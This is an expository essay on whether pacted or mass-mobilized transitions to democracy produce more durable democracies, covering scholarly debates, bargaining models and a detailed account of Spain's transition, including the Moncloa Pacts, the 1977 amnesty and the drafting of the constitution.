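# Elite Pacts and Mass Mobilization in Transitions to Democracy

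## Transitions, pacts and mobilization: the terms and the cases

Dictatorships gave way to elected governments in more than thirty countries from 1974 to 1990, first in southern Europe and later in Latin America, East Asia and the communist states of Eastern Europe. Samuel Huntington (1991), in *How Countries Democratize*, called these changes the third wave of democratization. He defined a wave as a period in which clearly more countries move to democracy than away from it. The first wave began in early nineteenth-century America and had produced about thirty democracies by the end of the First World War, but only twelve remained in 1942. A second wave followed the Allied victory and decolonization, and it was also reversed, by a series of military takeovers. After these reversals, observers could not assume that the third wave's democracies would last, and political scientists have argued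 ever since about whether the way a country left dictatorship affected whether its democracy survived.

Spain and Portugal began their transitions within two years of each other but took very different routes. In Spain, the dictator Francisco Franco died in November 1975, and his chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, made Adolfo Suárez prime minister in July 1976. The opposition wanted a clean break, with a provisional government and an assembly to write a new constitution. Suárez was strong enough to refuse, and he used the dictatorship's own legal procedures to dismantle it. Franco's legislature voted to end the regime, a referendum endorsed the reform, and the government legalized the parties, including the Communists. Party leaders then bargained, and in October 1977 the Socialists and Communists signed the Moncloa Pacts, which combined severe economic austerity with some social reforms.

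In Portugal, army officers tired of colonial wars that the government could not win overthrew the dictator Marcello Caetano in April 1974. The regime fell in a day, without negotiations. For the next nineteen months, demonstrators, strikers, parties and rival military factions fought over what should replace it. Huntington thinks that Communists and left-wing officers could well have taken power permanently, until troops under António Ramalho Eanes ended that possibility in November 1975. Spain and Portugal have both remained democracies. Did the difference between Spain's bargaining and Portugal's mass protest matter, and did the terms that each country set in those years survive?

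### The vocabulary

A *transition* is the interval between the breakdown of an authoritarian regime and the installation of its successor. Portugal's ran from the coup of April 1974 to the constitution of April 1976. The political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter defined the word this way in 1986, and they allowed for endings other than democracy, such as Iran's after the fall of the shah. In *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, Mainwaring (1989) accepted their definition but objected to their remark that the rulers tend to control whatever rules exist during a transition. He replied that this is true at the start, but that the rulers gradually lose the ability to set the rules alone.

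In *liberalization*, rulers loosen repression without accepting free elections. It usually comes before democratization but may not lead to it. Carlos Arias Navarro, Franco's last prime minister, proposed in February 1974 to permit political associations but no parties. Huntington thought such partial openings were unstable, because a little freedom led some people to demand democracy and others to demand a crackdown. When the Greek dictator Georgios Papadopoulos tried an opening in 1973, students demonstrated at the Athens Polytechnic, the regime crushed the protest, and a harsher officer, Dimitrios Ioannidis, took over. Scholars therefore divide both the ruling bloc and the opposition in two. In the ruling bloc, *hard-liners* reject any opening, while *soft-liners* would accept one on certain conditions. In the opposition, *moderates* are willing to guarantee the old rulers' interests and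 *radicals* are not.

A *pact* is a negotiated agreement between rulers and opposition leaders that sets rules and protects each side's vital interests. Uruguay's military officers reached one with opposition parties in 1984, over the objections of the National Party, whose leader was in prison. According to Huntington, departing soldiers almost always asked for immunity from prosecution for what they had done in power and continued autonomy for the armed forces. Terry Karl (1991), in *Getting to Democracy*, adds three subjects of bargaining. Politicians settle the rules of party competition, owners and unions settle property and labor issues, and in divided societies religious or ethnic groups settle how they will live together. In Eastern Europe the bargaining often took place at a *round table*, meaning formal talks between a communist government and its opposition, as in Poland in early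 1989.

*Mass mobilization* is organized collective action by large numbers of people, such as the marches in Leipzig and Berlin in the autumn of 1989. A *rupture* is a transition in which the old regime falls without negotiating its exit. Romania is the clearest example. In December 1989, the army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu, and a firing squad shot him after a summary trial.

Whatever route a transition takes, someone sets its *founding terms*, which are the constitution (such as Brazil's of 1988), the election rules, the amnesties and any powers reserved for the old rulers. The *founding election* is the first competitive national election after authoritarian rule, such as Argentina's in October 1983. Karl argues that by the time people vote, negotiators have already decided who may compete and which subjects are closed to debate, and she grants that there is something undemocratic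 about this. In Colombia, a deal at the end of the 1950s settled who would hold the presidency for years ahead. Venezuela's parties agreed on essentially the same economic program before voters chose among them.

Some terms of a transition bind later governments more tightly than others. An *authoritarian enclave* is a power or rule that the old regime leaves behind and that elected governments cannot easily change. Chile's 1980 constitution created one by giving Senate seats to appointees.

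*Durability*, finally, is how long a new democracy lasts before it breaks down. Nigerians elected a government in August 1979 and lost it to a coup at the end of 1983, a little over four years later. Durability is distinct from how democratic a country is. In 1989 Mainwaring counted Brazil as a democracy only with hesitation, because soldiers still interfered in politics and the country had not held a democratic presidential election since 1960. Brazil's democracy has nonetheless lasted for decades.

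### Two claims about what lasts

Huntington (1984) gave the best-known answer in *Will More Countries Become Democratic?*, writing that democracies that last "have seldom, if ever, been instituted" by mass popular action. In the next sentence, which Mainwaring also quotes, he says more mildly that democracy has nearly always come as much from above as from below. Taken together, this implies that crowds can help found a democracy, but that crowds acting alone have founded few that endured.

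Karl offers a possible explanation for the pattern behind Huntington's claim. Generals and wealthy families who did not want democracy may tolerate it if a pact protects what they care about most. Without that protection they have reason to overthrow it, and in Latin America they often did. Reforming governments with mass support were the most fragile in the region's history, and the military usually removed them. But Karl also links this record to the Cold War, when opponents could treat a mass movement as a Soviet one. If she is right, part of the pattern was specific to that period.

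The sociologist Ali Kadivar defends the rival view, that mass mobilization helps new democracies last. In an article summarized in the Watson Institute's *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2018), he tested Huntington's claim using a case study and statistics on half a century of new democracies. In a later book, he found that the longest episodes of pro-democracy protest led to the most durable new democracies.

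Karl's argument also gives this side some support. The guarantees that win over the powerful may stop a government from addressing poverty or inequality, and she expected democracies "frozen" in this way to be among the weakest. Drawing on both sides, she hypothesized that a transition is more likely to last if it rests on compromise and if as many people as possible take part through their own organizations.

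Mainwaring disagrees with Huntington about the roles of elites and mass movements in transitions. He agrees that mass action alone does not create enduring democracies, and that unions, peasant groups and church groups had limited impact until the ruling coalition split. But he argues that after the split, these groups pushed events further than the soft-liners had intended. Most of those who began liberalizing wanted to keep power or expected to win the elections they called.

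The dispute concerns whether democracy survives after a transition, a separate question from whether protest brings down a dictatorship. On that narrower question, Dahl et al. (2026) find in *Only a Moment in Time* that the effect of mobilization has varied by period.

### Twelve cases

Huntington sorted thirty-five countries by who took the lead in the transition. In sixteen *transformations*, reformers inside the regime led. In eleven *transplacements*, government and opposition acted jointly. In six *replacements*, the opposition led and the regime fell. Foreign intervention accounts for the other two. Many writers call transformation *reforma* and replacement *ruptura*, Spanish terms that come from the political scientist Juan Linz. Twelve of the countries matter most for the argument over pacts and mass mobilization.

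| Country | Opening | First free national election | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1974: army coup | April 1975 | Replacement |
| Greece | 1974: junta falls after defeat over Cyprus | November 1974 | Replacement |
| Spain | 1975: Franco dies | June 1977 | Transformation |
| Brazil | 1974: President Geisel starts a controlled opening | 1989, for president (indirect vote in 1985) | Transformation |
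| Argentina | 1982: defeat in the Falklands | October 1983 | Replacement |
| Uruguay | 1983: protests lead to talks | November 1984, with some leaders barred | Transplacement |
| Chile | 1988: Pinochet loses a plebiscite | December 1989 | Transformation |
| Poland | 1988: strikes | June 1989 in part, October 1991 in full | Transplacement |
| Hungary | 1988: party ousts János Kádár | March 1990 | Transformation |
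| Czechoslovakia | 1989: mass demonstrations | June 1990 | Transplacement |
| East Germany | 1989: exodus and demonstrations | March 1990 | Replacement |
| Romania | 1989: uprising | May 1990 | Replacement |

Some of these dates are conventions. Huntington puts Spain's first democratic election in March 1979, when Spaniards first voted under the new constitution, and he thinks it virtually impossible to say when Brazil stopped being a dictatorship.

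"Pacted" and "mobilized" are rough labels, because both are matters of degree and a country can be both. Huntington says that every case combined elements of more than one type. Almost all of them involved some mass action, but he judges it central in only about six, including four in the table (Poland, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Romania). A "replacement" is not always a case of "people power." Portugal counts as a replacement but is not among his six, presumably because the officers acted before the crowds did.

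Poland shows how closely the two routes can depend on each other. Huntington quotes a commentator in the Polish underground press who observed that the strikes of 1988 were strong enough to force the communists into talks but too weak for the leaders of Solidarity, the opposition trade union, to refuse them. Karl classifies transitions on two scales, from force to compromise and from elite to mass leadership, and she has to change Poland's position several times between Solidarity's rise and the election of 1989.

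Even apparently clear ruptures can be ambiguous. Argentina's parties rejected the terms the defeated generals proposed in 1982, and one observer concluded that the military had kept no powers or vetoes. Mainwaring, writing a few years later, thought the officers had protected some of their interests, and that the scale of their defeat had hidden this at the time.

### What each kind of evidence can show

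Theory, mostly bargaining models of how dictators leave, can show which promises each side would have reason to keep, but not how often real people behaved that way. Case histories show who conceded what and when, but historians can interpret the same case differently. Some think Brazil's generals lost control of the transition because of strikes in 1979 and 1980, while others point out that the generals still managed to refuse a direct presidential election in the mid-1980s. Comparing a single institution across countries, such as an amnesty or an election law, keeps the question small enough to check, but the countries were copying one another, which complicates the comparison. Hungarian leaders consulted Spanish ones in 1988 and 1989, and Huntington, in *Democracy's Third Wave*, lists this "snowballing" among the causes of the wave. Statistical studies cover the most cases. *What Makes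 Democracies Endure?* (1996) follows 224 regimes in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, and its list of what keeps a democracy alive includes affluence, growth with moderate inflation, declining inequality and parliamentary institutions. Any of these might explain a survival that a historian credits to a pact, although such studies reveal little about what the negotiators promised. Analogies with past transitions are better for suggesting what to look for in a new one than for predicting what will happen. Schmitter, in *Reflections on 'Transitology'*, warns that people who extrapolate from past data, or draw lessons from their predecessors' experience, are likely to make serious errors.

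A more basic problem is case selection. Looking for pacts only in the histories of lasting democracies leaves out the bargains that failed. Chile's military government opened a dialogue with the opposition after the protests of 1983, but regained its confidence as the economy recovered and reimposed the state of siege. Bolivia's officers agreed to a timetable for elections in 1978, and that attempt at democracy failed. Leaving out failures can also make mobilization look more effective than it is. Soldiers shot down protesters in Burma in 1988 and in Beijing in 1989, and since no democracy followed, no study of how long new democracies last will include them.

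Survival also varies too little among the best-known cases to show much about whether negotiated or mobilized transitions are better. With more than twenty-five years of hindsight, Schmitter reported that none of the southern European and Latin American countries he and O'Donnell had first compared had suffered a sudden return to autocracy, though a few showed signs of gradual decay. Judgments based on survival can also change over time. In 1991 Karl cited Venezuela's party leaders as a model of farsighted dealing, because a dominant group had given rivals a share of power that it could have kept. The democracy these leaders founded in 1958 lasted four decades, and then Venezuelans lost it under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

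## Theory: bargaining models of how dictators leave

Theories of bargaining suggest why some bargains between rulers and opposition held while others failed, which survival rates alone cannot explain. Many of these theories build on the political scientist Dankwart Rustow's 1970 article "Transitions to Democracy." Earlier scholars had mostly looked for preconditions for democracy. Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1959 that economic development favored democracy because it enlarged the middle class and eased conflict over scarce resources, as Ackerman recounts in *Democratización* (2006). Rustow replied that the conditions that sustain a democracy may differ from those that create one.

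Rustow's account has four phases, which Hermansson summarizes in *Democratization of Eastern Europe* (1992). First, the people of a country must agree on who belongs to it, which is the only background condition. Rival groups then fight a long political struggle that neither side can win. Their leaders eventually accept democratic rules as a compromise, and over the following years politicians and voters get used to them. Rustow drew on Turkey and Sweden, and returned to the Swedish case in *Sweden's Transition to Democracy* (1971). In 1907 Swedish conservatives accepted votes for nearly all men in exchange for proportional representation, which protected them against losing most of their seats.

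In Rustow's account, nobody has to be a convinced democrat at the start. Democracy becomes habitual because parties and voters gradually promote the politicians who do well under the new rules. Hermansson is more doubtful. He imagines a regime and an opposition that can each compromise or confront. If they meet only once, mutual compromise is stable only when both sides prefer it to getting their own way. If they meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's confrontations, and compromise becomes easier to sustain. He concludes that democrats must then be ready to defend democracy by undemocratic means.

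### Splits, pacts and the return of civil society

In 1986 O'Donnell and Schmitter applied similar reasoning to southern Europe and Latin America, in the concluding volume of a Woodrow Wilson Center project, *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*. Their account begins with a split inside the regime. Soft-liners may at first be as willing as hard-liners to use repression. They change their minds when they come to see that the regime will soon need elections of some kind to justify itself, and that it cannot wait too long before granting some freedoms (quoted in Biekart 2015).

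Mainwaring agrees that a united regime is unlikely to open, but he points out that the regime may split over issues other than democracy. Nationalists in the ruling bloc might object to free-market policies, for instance, and protesters can take advantage of the quarrel. Some rulers then start to favor liberalization because they want to limit their losses. He thinks something like this happened in Argentina between 1969 and 1973. Soft-liners can also benefit from the hard-liners' threats of a coup, which give the opposition a reason to be patient with the soft-liners.

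Once repression eases, groups that had been silent begin to organize again. O'Donnell and Schmitter called this the "resurrection" of civil society, and they expected the mobilization of unions, students, professional associations and neighborhood groups to be brief. Schmitter later recalled that political parties had usually done little to bring the dictatorships down. As soon as elections looked likely, the parties displaced the movements that had done more.

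O'Donnell and Schmitter thought pacts tended to follow a sequence. Military pacts come first, because officers will not leave until opposition leaders give them some assurance against prosecution and disorder. The parties then make a political pact to agree on election rules, share out offices and keep certain issues off the agenda. An economic pact may follow, in which unions accept wage restraint in return for legal rights or social spending.

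Like Karl, they admitted that pacts are an undemocratic means of pursuing democracy, since a few leaders, often from privileged groups, meet in private. Adam Przeworski, who took part in the project, explained in *Democratization Revisited* why its members accepted this: "We were concerned first and foremost about stopping the killing." He added that critics later attacked the group's willingness to compromise and its neglect of long-term causes.

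In *Dilemmas of Democratization in Latin America* (1990), Karl combined her two scales into four types of transition.

| | Mainly compromise | Mainly force |
|---|---|---|
| **Elites lead** | Pact | Imposition |
| **Masses lead** | Reform | Revolution |

Karl expected that imposition would tend to produce conservative democracies, and that pacts would produce democracies in which the main parties restrict competition. Reform would produce competitive but fragile democracies, and revolution would lead to dominance by one party. By "reform" she meant transitions led by mass movements, whereas in Spanish usage *reforma* is led by the regime.

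Schmitter describes how a pact could entrench a conservative democracy, as Karl feared. Negotiators choose in a hurry, with poor information, and their temporary deals set precedents that later end up in constitutions. He calls the results "birth defects." He notes that pacts and impositions, once rare, had become more common than reforms and revolutions by the time he and Karl drew up their categories.

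### The game between soft-liners and moderates

Przeworski used game theory to examine when soft-liners would choose democracy. He argued that rulers cannot open a dictatorship slightly and then stop. In Hermansson's reconstruction of this argument, the rulers' best outcome is a limited opening that the opposition accepts, and their worst is giving way to an opposition that keeps pushing. The opposition's best outcome is to push while the rulers give way, and its worst is an open clash. If the rulers open up, the opposition pushes. The rulers then repress the opposition, and it goes quiet. This tempts the rulers to open up again, so no combination of choices is stable.

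Hermansson thinks this explains why openings in communist countries before the late 1980s ended in renewed repression. He suggests that repression then became more damaging for the rulers, because communist governments had signed the Helsinki accords on human rights in 1975 and foreign media were paying more attention. An open clash became the worst outcome for the rulers too, and giving way became their best choice whatever the opposition did.

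Przeworski's *Democracy and the Market* (1991) divides the regime into hard-liners and soft-liners, whom he calls reformers, and the opposition into moderates and radicals. Soft-liners can ally with hard-liners or moderates, and moderates can ally with soft-liners or radicals. The rankings below illustrate his argument, with 4 as the best outcome and 1 as the worst. The soft-liners' ranking comes first in each pair.

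| | Moderates ally with radicals | Moderates ally with soft-liners |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft-liners ally with hard-liners** | Dictatorship survives unchanged (2, 1) | Dictatorship survives with concessions (4, 2) |
| **Soft-liners ally with moderates** | Democracy without guarantees (1, 4) | Democracy with guarantees (3, 3) |

With these rankings, soft-liners do better by siding with the hard-liners whatever the moderates do (2 is better than 1, and 4 is better than 3). The moderates can see this and settle for concessions, so the dictatorship survives. Guarantees raise the value of democracy to the soft-liners from 1 to 3, but the soft-liners would still rather keep power.

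If the soft-liners expect to win a good share of the vote, they might rank democracy with guarantees at 4 and a dictatorship with concessions at 3. A pact would still not be stable, because once the soft-liners have committed themselves to democracy, the moderates can do better by joining the radicals and dropping the guarantees. Soft-liners who expect this will go back to the hard-liners. A pact becomes stable only if the moderates also prefer it to a democracy without guarantees, perhaps because they fear a coup or the radicals.

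Real politicians know the odds less well than the players in this game do. In an earlier paper, *Some problems in the study of the transition to democracy*, Przeworski classed soft-liners and moderates as averse to risk, and hard-liners and the most uncompromising opponents as paying little attention to it. A ruling-bloc member's gain from backing change also depends on how many colleagues back it. In *Transitions by Agreement*, Josep Colomer used a finer scheme for Spain, with six groups that rank continuity, reform and rupture differently. He found that a pact was possible in games where players who pursue their own interests separately end up worse off than if they cooperated.

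None of these models implies that an opening will succeed. *Democracy and the Market* lists reversals in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1981. Some transitions also stall, leaving elected governments still under threat of military intervention.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Guarantees are worth little if a new government can ignore them. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, saw this as the basic problem for departing dictators, who lose much of their bargaining power as soon as they leave office. A simple example with made-up numbers shows why this commitment problem can prevent a deal that would benefit everyone.

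Suppose control of the state is worth 80 a year under a dictatorship, with the generals taking 60 and everyone else getting 20. Democracy would attract aid and trade and raise the total to 100. The opposition offers the generals 65 a year to leave and would keep 35, so both sides would gain. After they leave, however, the generals can enforce the promise only by threatening a coup. If a fight would destroy 40 of the 100 and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest, a coup is worth 30 to the generals. The new government can therefore cut their share to 31 without provoking one. The generals foresee this and stay in power because they already get 60.

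In *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, Fearon and Francois (2026) argue that a constitution protecting the generals would not be enough to solve the problem, because the new government could reject it as something the dictators imposed. They think the old elite must keep direct control of some sources of income. Suppose the generals keep companies and ministries worth 65 a year. The government would then have to start the fight, and it would expect to get 30 from fighting, less than the 35 it already has. So it leaves the generals alone, and they can give up the presidency without losing that income.

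This arrangement lasts only as long as the army remains strong. If the generals' chance of winning a fight falls to one in four, the government can expect 45 from a confrontation, so it has a reason to challenge them. Fearon and Francois expect many protections to lapse gradually in this way as democracy consolidates. A slow decline need not deter the generals from leaving power, because they still receive their share for years. But if they expect a sharp fall in their power, they may stage a coup while they can still win.

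Myanmar illustrates both the arrangement and its danger. The army's 2008 constitution gave it a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block amendments, and control of the defense, home affairs and border ministries. Relatives and friends of the generals ran conglomerates well placed to profit from the foreign investment that followed the opening. The constitution also barred the opposition leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, from the presidency. Her party won the 2015 election overwhelmingly and created a new post from which she could lead the government. The army seized power again in February 2021. Fearon and Francois use Myanmar to illustrate their model, so the model's fit with this case is weak evidence that it holds elsewhere.

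In a model that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed between 2000 and 2006, poor citizens can threaten a revolution only occasionally, when protest happens to be strong. The rulers would like to buy them off by promising future redistribution, but everyone knows the rulers will break that promise once the protests end. Elections make the promise believable because they give poor citizens power over future taxes.

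Suppose that crowds can threaten a revolution one year in five, and that a revolution would be worth 10 a year to them, or 50 over five years. The rulers can pay them at most 40 in the year of the threat, and the crowds expect nothing in the other four, so they would revolt. They would accept elections instead if elections would bring them 12 a year, or 60 over five years. A movement strong enough to threaten revolution every year might not get democracy, because the rulers could buy it off each year and it would have reason to believe their promises to keep paying.

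Fearon and Francois object that this account makes democracy too safe for the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson consider only taxes that take the same proportion of everyone's income, which protects the rich from losing everything. If a new government could also confiscate property or prosecute its former rulers, the elite might prefer to repress the revolt. The disagreement is partly about which kind of transition is typical. Acemoglu and Robinson model rulers who face a large but temporary threat of revolt. Fearon and Francois model rulers who face a small, constant threat and leave because they expect democracy to bring more aid and investment. They add that foreign aid will tempt such rulers to leave only if they can keep part of it afterward.

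### Pressure from below

Most of these models treat elites' preferences as fixed. Elisabeth Jean Wood's *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) argues that years of insurgency can change them. In El Salvador, civil war made export agriculture less profitable, and many wealthy families moved their money into commerce and other businesses that depended less on repressing rural workers. In South Africa, strikes and township protests reduced business confidence and investment. In both countries, economic elites came to think they could prosper under democracy and pressed the regime to negotiate. If Wood is right, some elites may accept democracy even after their formal guarantees expire, because they no longer need what the guarantees protected.

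Crowds can also change beliefs about who would win a fight, sometimes very quickly. Hermansson suggests that communist regimes collapsed when both sides stopped expecting the rulers to win an open conflict. To explain the speed, he borrows the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, in which each person joins a protest once enough others have joined. In a group of ten, if one person will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on, then all ten end up protesting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the protest stops at a single person. A tiny change in attitudes can therefore decide whether the rulers face a few dissidents or most of the population, and neither rulers nor opposition can easily foresee it.

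The sociologists John Higley and Michael Burton put much less weight on crowds. In *The Elite Variable in Democratic Transitions and Breakdowns* (1989), they argued that democracies are unstable when rival elites distrust one another and see politics as a fight for survival. A rare "elite settlement" can change this. In a settlement, leaders who have fought a costly conflict without a clear winner resolve their most serious disputes through quick, largely secret negotiations. Higley and Burton's examples include England in 1688–89 and Venezuela in 1958. Venezuela's later breakdown is a problem for the theory. The theory also risks circularity, because scholars may call a deal a settlement only after seeing that it lasted.

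*Adding Collective Actors to Collective Outcomes* (1997), by Ruth Berins Collier and James Mahoney, replied to elite-centered accounts by arguing that organized labor had done much more than react to openings that soft-liners created. In Spain, Peru and Argentina, strikes and labor protest helped destabilize the regimes and upset the rulers' plans for controlled change. In Brazil and Uruguay, unions helped widen openings that had already begun. Their argument concerns why elites negotiated and how far they had to go, so it could be true even if Higley and Burton are right about what makes a settlement last. The historical sociologist Barrington Moore had made a similar point in the 1960s. In a passage that Ackerman quotes, Moore grants that moderate statesmen mattered but insists that people who were rarely moderate had created the situations those statesmen worked in.

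### What the theories predict about durability

Schmitter later explained the survival of new democracies in two ways that do not depend on a pact. He came to believe that they lasted partly because they changed property, inequality and the distribution of power so little, less than activists or scholars had expected. Wealthy people found that elected governments protected their interests at least as well as dictators had, so they lost a major reason to want dictatorship back. He also concluded that he and O'Donnell had underestimated outside organizations, above all the European Union, which rewarded democratic behavior and punished threats to reverse it. A pact might therefore look successful in a country where its guarantees made little difference.

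The theories disagree enough for evidence from many countries to separate some of them.

| Theory | A new democracy should last longer if | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Rustow | the compromise followed a long stalemate | one-sided victories that produce equally durable democracies |
| O'Donnell and Schmitter; Higley and Burton | rival leaders guaranteed each other's vital interests | ruptures that last as long as pacted transitions |
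| Przeworski | parties that lose elections expect to win later ones | survival where the old rulers' allies have no electoral future |
| Fearon and Francois | the old elite kept real resources and lost its power to stage a coup slowly | paper guarantees that hold after that power has gone |
| Acemoglu and Robinson | inequality is moderate, so elites gain less from a coup | no link between inequality and breakdown |
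| Wood | mobilization changed how elites make their money | elites that turn against democracy once protest fades |

Collier and Mahoney mainly explain how dictatorships end, so they make no clear prediction about survival. Critics have questioned parts of the pact theories. Nancy Bermeo doubts that the opposition has to be moderate, and Michael McFaul argues that democracy in the former communist countries often came from lopsided victories by democrats.

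A fair test must also account for the kind of dictatorship that came before. Geddes found strong evidence that richer countries are more likely to be democratic and that regimes of all kinds are more likely to fall during economic downturns, but little general support for most other claims about transitions. She proposed that military, single-party and personal dictatorships tend to end in different ways. If soldiers are more willing to negotiate than a dictator who rules through family and friends, a finding that democracies last longer after pacts than after ruptures may partly reflect what the two kinds of regime left behind.

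## Case history: Spain's negotiated transition

Spain is the standard example of a transition by pact. The political scientist Omar Encarnación (2003) writes in *The Legacy of Transitions* that soft-liners and opposition leaders bargained over virtually every step, first at private dinners and later in formal accords. But the best-known written agreements date from October 1977 or later. By that October, Franco had been dead for almost two years, and Spaniards had elected a parliament four months earlier. The government had already pushed through a reform alone, and the country had gone through its most intense labor unrest since the Civil War.

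### Strikes and reform, 1975 to 1977

Arias Navarro stayed on as prime minister after Franco died and offered little reform. Strikes spread through Madrid and other industrial areas in early 1976. In the Basque city of Vitoria that March, police drove strikers out of a church with tear gas and opened fire, killing five. The king forced Arias out in July and appointed Suárez.

The sociologist José María Maravall, whose research Encarnación uses, concluded that pressure from workers was one cause of the regime's crisis. Workers who went on strike under Franco risked losing their jobs or going to prison, so even a pay dispute challenged the regime. Marchers also called for an amnesty and regional self-government. Communists did much of the organizing. They led the largest illegal union, the Workers' Commissions (CCOO), and were active in neighborhood associations. More than two-thirds of the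 delegates at one Communist Party congress belonged to such associations. Encarnación therefore rejects the idea that the protests were spontaneous. This organization mattered later because leaders who could call protests could also offer to restrain them.

Suárez responded with the Law for Political Reform, which provided for a parliament elected by universal suffrage. Franco's legislature passed it in November 1976 by 425 votes to 59. A general strike that month did not stop it, and in December 94% of voters approved it in a referendum, although the opposition had urged them to abstain. In *Los pactos en las transiciones democráticas* (2017), the historian Álvaro Soto Carmona calls the law a bridge from the dictatorship to democracy. The law also gave Suárez an advantage in the later bargaining, because there would be no provisional government and the monarchy was already in place.

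The hardest remaining question was whether to let the Communists compete in elections. In September 1976 Suárez had assured the military that he would not legalize the Communist Party. In January 1977 right-wing gunmen killed five people at a labor lawyers' office in Madrid, and the Communists kept the huge funeral march peaceful. Suárez legalized the party on April 9, arguing that it was better to measure its support by votes than by unrest in the streets. In an exchange that nobody voted on, the Communist leader, Santiago Carrillo, accepted the monarchy and gave up on a revolutionary break with the old regime.

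Soto Carmona thinks that civil society drove the transition through protest and voting until the election of June 1977, and that party elites became decisive afterward. His division fits the dates better than the usual label of "pacted" transition, which describes how Spaniards wrote the new regime's rules more accurately than how they ended the old regime. The main exception is the deal over the Communist Party, which elites made before the election. Strikers made it harder to continue the dictatorship after Franco's death, but they could not impose the clean break that the opposition wanted.

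### The Moncloa Pacts

Suárez's party, the Union of the Democratic Center (UCD), won the election without a majority and faced an economic crisis. Consumer prices were on course to average about 25% higher in 1977 than in 1976. Enrique Fuentes Quintana, the economy minister, believed that Spain's Second Republic had collapsed in the 1930s partly because its politicians could not agree on how to handle a depression. He wanted the opposition to share responsibility for dealing with the crisis.

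Fuentes Quintana first proposed a social pact with the unions and the left. Araya Gómez recounts in *«Asegurar el pan y la libertad»* that they refused because they expected workers to bear most of the cost. CCOO was willing to talk but not to sign. Fuentes Quintana then combined the austerity measures with social and political reforms and negotiated with the parties in parliament instead, without the unions.

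*Los Pactos de la Moncloa* (Presidencia del Gobierno, 1977), the official text of the pacts, limited growth in each company's wage bill to 20% in 1978, or 22% including seniority and promotions. The government aimed to hold average inflation to 22%. The pacts based raises on expected inflation instead of past inflation, which employers had used before. If pay rose by 20% and prices by 22%, workers' pay would buy about 1.6% less. With the same rise in prices, a raise that matched the previous year's 25% inflation would have let them buy about 2.5% more.

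The government could withdraw credit and tax benefits from companies that broke the limit. A company could dismiss up to 5% of its staff if union demands had pushed pay above the limit. Workers got some protection in return, since the parties could revise the limit if prices rose by more than 11.5% in the first half of 1978. But price rises caused by a weaker peseta, energy costs or exceptional farming conditions did not count.

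In exchange, the government promised to raise state investment by 30%, put 60 billion pesetas into unemployment insurance and borrow 40 billion to build schools. The state's share of social security funding would rise from under 3.5% to 8.2% in a year, and pension increases would favor the poorest pensioners. A second agreement covered press freedom, the rights of assembly and association, the police, military justice and criminal laws that affected women in particular.

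CCOO's leader, Marcelino Camacho, defended the pacts as a way to secure "bread and freedom" and credited them to workers' struggles. Araya Gómez finds this unconvincing, because the strikers had been fighting against wage limits. The rival socialist union, the General Union of Workers (UGT), criticized the deal, and employers accused the UCD of carrying out a socialist program.

The wage limit came before many of the reforms promised in exchange. By December 1977 a labor magazine was complaining that the government had imposed the limit by decree while the benefits for workers lagged. Many of the reforms did follow. Parliament introduced a progressive income tax and a wealth tax, and in 1978 it decriminalized adultery and contraception. According to figures Encarnación cites, social spending rose from 9.2% of GDP in 1975 to 13.9% in 1986, although the Socialists governed for the last four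 of those years and deserve some of the credit.

Inflation fell to about 14% by 1982 but did not drop below 10% until 1985, according to Serrano Sanz (1994). Unemployment reached 16% in the early 1980s. The pacts probably helped slow inflation, but they did not protect workers from the crisis.

The wage limit was temporary, but unions and employers negotiated further agreements until 1986, some without CCOO. In December 1988 both big unions called a general strike against a Socialist government, so years of bargaining had not ended their ability to mobilize.

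### An amnesty for both sides

Eleven days before the party leaders signed the Moncloa Pacts, the lower house of parliament passed an amnesty law. The vote was 296 in favor and 2 against, with 18 abstentions and 1 invalid vote (Congreso de los Diputados, 1977). The law set different conditions for three periods.

| When the act began | What the amnesty covered |
|---|---|
| Before December 15, 1976, the date of the reform referendum | All politically motivated offenses, including killings |
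| From then until the election of June 15, 1977 | The same, if the aim was also to restore liberties or win regional autonomy |
| From then until October 6, 1977 | The same, if there was no serious violence against people |

The law also restored dismissed workers' rights and let civil servants return to their posts. Two further clauses extended the amnesty to officials and police, covering offenses they had committed while investigating the amnestied acts and offenses against people exercising their rights.

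The left had wanted an amnesty long before it had to consider protecting policemen, and the Communists had made one the centerpiece of their policy of national reconciliation, which dated from 1956. Amnesties in July 1976 and March 1977 had left some opponents of the regime in prison, and people had died in protests demanding their release, particularly in the Basque Country. Camacho, who had spent years in prison, told the chamber that the Communists had "buried our dead and our grudges." Xabier Arzalluz, a Basque nationalist, asked for "a forgetting by all for all" and pointed out that the state had also used terror.

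Fear of the army affected the terms. Donato Fuejo, a socialist who had sat on the drafting committee, described the text as a compromise between members who put absolute justice first and those who worried that democracy might not survive a confrontation. He suspected that powerful institutions outside parliament had set conditions. Officers whom the regime had expelled for supporting democracy recovered their pensions but not their commands, which several speakers regretted.

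Alianza Popular, the party closest to the old regime, abstained. Its spokesman, Antonio Carro, objected to freeing terrorists and wanted a guarantee that this amnesty would be the last. The government and most of the opposition had agreed on the protection for officials, so it was not simply the right's condition for supporting the law.

### Seven drafters and a deliberately open text

By then the same politicians were working on a constitution. Suárez's government had planned to write the draft itself, but the left objected, and the parties gave the job to seven deputies. Three came from the UCD and one each from the Socialists, the Communists, Alianza Popular and the Catalan nationalists. The Socialists gave up a second place so that the Catalans could have one, but the Basque Nationalist Party had none.

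One of the seven drafters, Miguel Herrero de Miñón, later estimated that they had completed about 90% of the text by the end of 1977. The rest was harder, and after open arguments in committee, party leaders settled the main disputes in private meetings. Soto Carmona thinks this hurt the quality of the legal drafting.

The left conceded the most on the monarchy. The Socialists proposed a republic in committee, lost the vote and accepted the result. No left-wing party in parliament pressed for a separate referendum on the king, so voters could reject him only by rejecting the whole constitution. In return, the constitution left him with largely ceremonial duties.

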